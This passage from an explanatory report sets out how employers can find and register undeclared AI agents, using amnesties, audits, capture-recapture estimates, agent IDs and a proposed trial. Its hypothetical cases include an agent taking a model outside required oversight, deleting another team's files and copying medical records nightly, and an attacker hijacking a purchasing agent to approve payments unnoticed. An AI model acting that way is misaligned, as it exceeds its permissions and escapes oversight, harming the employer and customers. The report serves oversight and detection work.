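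Reporting a breach of SB 53 is the more promising route to protection. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to its released models and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. If an employee's agent took a model outside the oversight that the framework requires, the company might be in breach, and the act might protect an eligible employee who reported it. That would help a safety researcher with an unapproved agent more than the engineer.

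European law protects more people. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects workers in any role who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. It prohibits retaliation such as dismissal, a withheld promotion or a negative performance review, so it covers the lukewarm review that an ordinary amnesty leaves out.

But the directive covers breaches of EU law in certain fields, and a company's rule that staff must register their agents isn't EU law. Data protection is one of those fields, so the insurance analyst might have a stronger claim to protection than the engineer if the insurer is in the EU and the nightly copying broke data protection law.

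Even then, the directive protects the engineer only for making the report. People remain liable under ordinary law for acts that are unrelated to reporting or weren't necessary to reveal the breach, and building the agent was hardly necessary. An employer could say it was disciplining the engineer for giving an agent access to the training computers and would have done the same to anyone it caught.

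Under SB 53 that argument may be harder to make. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. If the company learned of the agent only from the report, the employee can argue that there would have been no punishment without it. The company would answer that it punished the employee for using the agent, and that the report was only how it found out. It is uncertain how a court would rule, and few engineers would want to be the test case.

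In practice, the engineer depends on a promise from the employer. An AI developer that wants to hear about unapproved agents has to write that promise itself and say that it covers people who report their own agents. The promise could exclude anyone who deliberately copied model weights or switched off monitoring. The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires isn't a substitute, because the company can't supervise an agent without knowing whose it is.

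A company that promises not to punish staff for using unapproved agents should extend the promise to what the agents did. Suppose an engineer's agent has deleted another team's files. If the promise covers only the use of the agent, the engineer's safest choice is to register it and not mention the deletion, and the other team would keep looking for a fault in its own code.

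## How to combine declarations and audits in one register

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for finding undeclared agents, so the one below relies on judgement where evidence is missing. It is meant for an ordinary employer such as the insurance company, and its first four steps take about three months.

| Step | Timing | Evidence for it | What is still judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
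| Publish the rule and a fast approval route | Two weeks before the amnesty | Many employees don't know the rules, and hospital staff often didn't recognize harm as reportable | How fast approval has to be |
| Open an amnesty with written terms | 30 days | Disclosures of foreign accounts rose when the US combined an amnesty with a crackdown | The length and nearly all the terms |
| Announce a later audit | The day the amnesty opens | Most studies found that companies reported more violations where inspections were common | Whether employees react as companies do |
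| Run the audit | From the day the amnesty closes | Chart reviews found far more harm in hospitals than staff had reported | Which systems to search first |
| Keep a permanent channel with self-report credit | From then on | Pilots make heavy use of a channel that protects them from penalties | How large the credit should be |

The rule has to describe agents in words people will recognize, such as "anything that acts in your accounts without you approving each step". Forrester advises employers to be very conservative by default about personal agents. That may suit a company with no agents yet, but it discourages disclosure where people already rely on them. Telling staff in advance which agents they can keep would work better there.

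The company also needs enough reviewers. If 120 people disclose agents and two reviewers can each handle three a day, the last person waits 20 working days for an answer. A company that can't review disclosures promptly should postpone the amnesty.

### What the amnesty should promise

No study has compared different terms for an AI amnesty, so these are suggestions:

| Question | Suggested term |
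|---|---|
| Who receives disclosures? | A small team that has no say over the employee's pay or promotion |
| What does it ask? | What the agent does, what it can reach, what it has created, and which actions nobody checks |
| Who else finds out? | The manager learns what the agent does, but not that it came in through the amnesty |
| What does the promise cover? | Past unapproved use and the agent's mistakes, in both discipline and performance reviews |
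| What does it exclude? | Deliberate theft, deliberate harm to others, and knowingly false answers |
| Can the employee keep the agent during the review? | Yes, but a person must approve payments, deletions and messages to customers |
| What if the agent is an urgent danger? | The team can stop it the same day, and the promise still holds |

The manager will usually have to know about the agent, but not that the employee broke a rule. The company can keep that from the manager by using one form for both the amnesty and ordinary registrations. Only the team that receives the forms would know which were which. The company should also warn employees that it may have to give their names to a regulator.

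The exclusions depend on what the employee intended, not on how risky the agent is. The insurance analyst's agent copied customers' medical details every night, which may have broken privacy law, but the analyst was trying to answer claims faster. The promise should therefore cover the analyst, even if the company has to notify the customers, but not someone who built an agent to sell those details.

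Letting people keep their agents during the review removes much of their reason to stay silent. The analyst's agent could keep drafting replies while the analyst pressed "send". But NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" without thinking. Few actions should therefore need approval.

If an agent has to stop immediately, the team should save its records if it can do so safely, then cancel its access and look for anything it left running, such as the nightly script. Withdrawing the promise in such cases would be a mistake, because the owners of the most dangerous agents would then have the most reason to say nothing. The company could instead help them with the work the agent had been doing.

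### What companies do with the tools they find

Employees will want to know how likely they are to lose their agents. Canale and Soulis cite a study that traced what happened to 27 shadow IT systems after organizations discovered them. The researchers interviewed people who had built, used or managed the systems at organizations based in Germany and Switzerland. Most of the interviews took place in 2015 and 2016.

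| What happened to the system | Number |
|---|---|
| The organization shut it down without a replacement | 4 |
| The organization replaced it | 11 |
| The IT department took it over | 4 |
| The department that had built it kept it | 8 |

Fifteen of the 27 systems were discontinued, which is close to the 50% chance of losing an agent in the earlier worked example. But only four departments were left without a replacement.

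Nearly all the systems that organizations stopped had technical faults, such as an outdated platform, and also depended on a supplier or on one or two people who might leave. Most of the systems they kept had neither problem. How widely a system was used also mattered, since organizations kept six of the eight most widely used systems.

In one case, an employee built a planning database so disorganized that it caused serious planning failures. The company replaced it, but asked the employee to help build the new version instead of treating them as a culprit. The employee willingly shared what they knew. The insurer could treat the analyst the same way and ask for help replacing the agent, which runs on a home computer and which nobody else understands.

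These were ordinary databases and business programs, and the study covered only systems that people were willing to discuss. Companies may be stricter with agents, which can act on their own. An employer could give its staff better information by publishing its own figures partway through the amnesty, for example that 34 of the first 40 agents were kept.

### When to search before asking

The best argument for a quiet audit first is that some agents can do serious damage while the company waits for people to come forward. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. In their example, an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's rights, changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alarm because the activity looks like a trusted agent's normal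 work in the records.

Suppose a company suspects that it has three undeclared agents able to pay suppliers, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of causing a $2 million loss. Over a 30-day amnesty, the expected loss is about $180,000, which is more than a few extra disclosures of calendar assistants are worth. Announcing the amnesty also gives a dishonest employee a month to delete the evidence.

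But an unannounced search of everything would weaken the later amnesty, as the economic models predict, and may be illegal in countries such as France.

A narrow check avoids most of these problems. Before the announcement, the company could review which programs and accounts can make payments, change medical records or control other people's access. It can often do this from the permissions and logs it already keeps, without scanning anyone's laptop. It should stop anything dangerous and offer the owners the same terms it will offer everyone else. The rest of the company can then follow the usual order.

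If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in a particular agent, the company should search for that agent everywhere at once. The law may still limit how the company searches, so it should agree on an emergency procedure with staff representatives beforehand.

### Estimating what both lists missed

After the amnesty and the audit, the company has two incomplete lists of agents. Biologists use two incomplete counts to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share is marked. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for lists of people, deaths or agents.

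Suppose employees declare 120 agents, the audit discovers 200, and 60 are on both lists. The audit found 60 of the 120 declared agents, or half. If it also found half of all the agents in use, then the 200 it discovered are half of the total, and about 400 exist:

total = declared × discovered ÷ on both lists = 120 × 200 ÷ 60 = 400

The company knows about 260 of them (120 + 200 − 60), which leaves 140 that neither list contains. Its coverage is about 65%.

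*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used the same reasoning to estimate how many deaths had gone unreported, by comparing official records with church records. Its formula gives the number missing from both lists directly, by multiplying the cases found only on the first list by those found only on the second, then dividing by the cases on both. Here that is 60 × 140 ÷ 60, or 140 again.

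Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 350 to 475. Estimates for small companies are much less precise. With 12 agents declared, 20 discovered and six on both lists, the estimate is 40, but the range is about 29 to 79. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* also lacked a precise estimate, because its three lists of patients overlapped too little.

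The two lists also have to count the same things. *Estimating the completeness of death registration* explains that both sources must cover the same area, use the same definitions and allow reliable matching. For agents, the company could count each person's use of one agent during the same 30 days. Errors in the lists can change the estimate considerably:

| Error | Corrected or mistaken figure | Estimate |
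|---|---|---|
| None | 60 on both lists | 400 |
| The company fails to match 20 agents that are on both lists | 40 on both lists | 600 |
| 20 of the 200 discoveries are ordinary scripts, and the company removes them | 180 discovered | 360 |

Timing can cause errors too. If people switch off agents after declaring them, the audit can't find those agents, so the overlap between declarations and audit findings shrinks and the estimate comes out too high.

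### When the easiest agents to find are also declared

The most serious assumption is that an agent's chance of being declared has nothing to do with how easy it is to discover. This is probably false, because scans tend to miss home-made agents, and the owners of those agents may not declare them because they don't realize such tools count as agents.

The following company would get exactly the same lists as before, although it has 600 agents instead of 400:

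| | Commercial agents | Home-made agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Declared | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Discovered by the audit | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| On both lists | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The company can't see the first row, so it would conclude that it knows of 65% of its agents, when it knows of only 43%. Calculating separately for each type gives the correct figure of 300 for commercial agents. It gives no figure for home-made agents, because none are on both lists, but the company at least learns where its audit is failing.

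An announced audit makes this bias worse. The economic models predict that people will disclose their agents when they expect the company to find them anyway, so the announcement mostly adds declarations of agents that the audit would have found. The company should therefore treat the 140 missing agents as a likely minimum, if it has matched the lists carefully.

The estimate will be too high if the company stops scanning teams that have declared an agent, because fewer agents will appear on both lists. To keep the lists as independent as possible, the people running the audit shouldn't use the register to decide where to look. The company should also close the list of declarations before it notifies anyone about an agent found by the scan. Otherwise, agents declared because of a notice will appear on both lists and make the estimate too low.

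*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes the same difficulty with records of deaths at work in Norway. If the police and labor inspectors learn of a death, the doctor who examines the body probably does too, so the same deaths tend to appear on several lists. With only two lists, it's impossible to tell whether this is happening. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three.

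*Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture* shows how a third list helps. Researchers had three lists of breast cancer cases, from a laboratory registry, doctors' team meetings and a screening programme. Comparing the meeting and screening lists gave an estimate of 958 cases, but comparing the meeting list with the registry gave 814, and comparing the screening list with the registry gave 766. Using the registry, the researchers confirmed that patients in the screening records were less likely to appear in the meeting records, which had pushed the first estimate up. They merged those two lists, compared the result with the registry and estimated about 803 cases.

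An employer could get its third list by counting the laptop scan and the search of account permissions and payment records as separate lists. Three lists still wouldn't reveal an agent that none of them could contain, such as one on a personal computer whose owner will never declare it. A list experiment could provide a rough check.

### Keeping the register up to date

The company needs terms for agents that people build after the amnesty closes. For example, it could give people three weeks from the day they learn that they have an agent to declare. It could impose no penalty for declaring within that time, a written warning for declaring later, and ordinary discipline if an audit finds the agent first. The exact penalties are a matter of judgement, but employees must be better off declaring an agent than risking its discovery.

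The company should repeat the audit at irregular intervals and ask people to explain what it finds, much as airlines ask crews to explain unusual flight data. It also has to remove old entries. *Who Governs the Machine?* recommends giving each entry a review date and cancelling an agent's access when the company retires the agent. The company could make access expire every 90 days unless the owner confirms that they still use the agent. An agent whose owner has left would then stop working instead of running unattended.

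### Making declaration part of building an agent

People can't forget to declare an agent if they have to register it to make it work. Suppose the analyst needs a separate account for the agent before it can read the claims mailbox. When requesting the account, the analyst tells the company who owns the agent, what it is for and what it can access, so the same request can create the register entry.

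*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines identifiers that show which agent took an action, monitoring that flags problems as they happen, and logs that investigators can read afterwards. An identifier attached to each email or database request would let the insurer separate the agent's work from the analyst's. The logs would show which customers' records the agent had opened.

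Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The ID could also link to any other instances that this one had created. If the analyst's agent started five helpers, the company could trace all five back to it. Because another program could use the same ID, they also suggest digital signatures to show that an ID is genuine and a way to tie it to the instance's output.

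IDs wouldn't help with the nightly script, which copies records without calling a model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that giving an ID to every ordinary program may be infeasible. If the script used the agent's account, the insurer could still trace it and stop the copying by closing that account. The insurer could do neither if the script used the analyst's own password.

Giving agents separate accounts is therefore the most useful first step. NIST says agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, linked to the person who runs them. Many agents don't have these yet. *The Integrator Advantage* cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 68% of organizations couldn't clearly distinguish human actions from agent actions. NIST adds that agents running locally under a user's account make a central register hard to maintain.

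Much of the necessary technology already exists. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists standards that a planned NIST project might use, including OAuth and SCIM. OAuth lets a program act for someone with limited permissions and without their password. SCIM can create and remove accounts across many systems. According to NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project has published a summary of comments but is still collecting more, so companies don't yet have a finished guide to follow.

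Companies can already buy registers that combine declared and discovered agents. Microsoft announced one that would cover agents with a Microsoft identity and agents that an organization chooses to register, and planned to add shadow agents later (Microsoft, 2025). It began selling the register, Agent 365, in May 2026 for $15 per user per month (Microsoft, 2026). An insurer that bought it for 2,000 employees would pay $360,000 a year. At launch, customers in an early-access programme could find OpenClaw on Windows computers and block common ways of running it. A preview feature also imported agents from Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

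A combined register can make coverage harder to estimate if it lists agents without showing whether each was declared, found by an audit scan, or both. Each entry should record every way the company learned of the agent, with dates. Mandatory registration at creation also needs its own label, because it doesn't show how willing people are to disclose.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that detailed records of an agent can amount to records of its user. If an analyst's agent reads every email the analyst receives, its log shows much of the analyst's working day. Without limits on who can read these logs, employees may avoid registered agents to protect their privacy. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs for now, and would still let systems without IDs use services. An employer can reasonably be stricter about access to the medical records it holds.

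### A trial that could settle the order

A large company could test an amnesty and an audit by assigning its departments at random to four groups:

| | No announced audit | Announced audit |
|---|---|---|
| **No amnesty** | 10 departments | 10 departments |
| **Amnesty** | 10 departments | 10 departments |

Comparing departments is better than comparing individuals, because colleagues talk to each other and often share agents. All 40 departments would get the same rule, approval route and form, and the company would first check the most dangerous systems in every department. Employees in departments without an amnesty would keep whatever protection the normal rules gave them. After three months, the company would offer every department the arrangement that had worked best.

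The main outcome would be coverage, which requires a separate estimate of how many agents each department uses. The company can't use the audit's own scan for this, because agents that the scan missed would be absent from both the known agents and the total, making the audited departments look almost perfect. Outside researchers could choose 20 people at random in each department and go through their work with them, after promising not to give the company their names. Some people would still hide an agent, but the researchers would use the same method in all four groups.

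Suppose average coverage were 10% with neither measure, 20% with an amnesty alone, 35% with an audit alone and 60% with both. The amnesty would have added 10 points without an audit and 25 points with one, which would support the economists' prediction that an amnesty works better when people expect a search. The researchers should also report declarations separately, since an audit can raise coverage without persuading anyone to come forward.

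Forty departments may be too few to test that prediction. If coverage typically varies by 15 percentage points between similar departments, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 13 points from either measure. The extra effect of combining the two would have to be about 27 points to be detected as reliably, well above the 15-point extra effect in this example. Several companies would probably have to run the same trial and pool their results.

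This design tests whether to use each measure, but not which should come first. For that, the company would need two more groups that received both measures in opposite orders. It should also count new unregistered agents six months later, in case some people were waiting for another amnesty.
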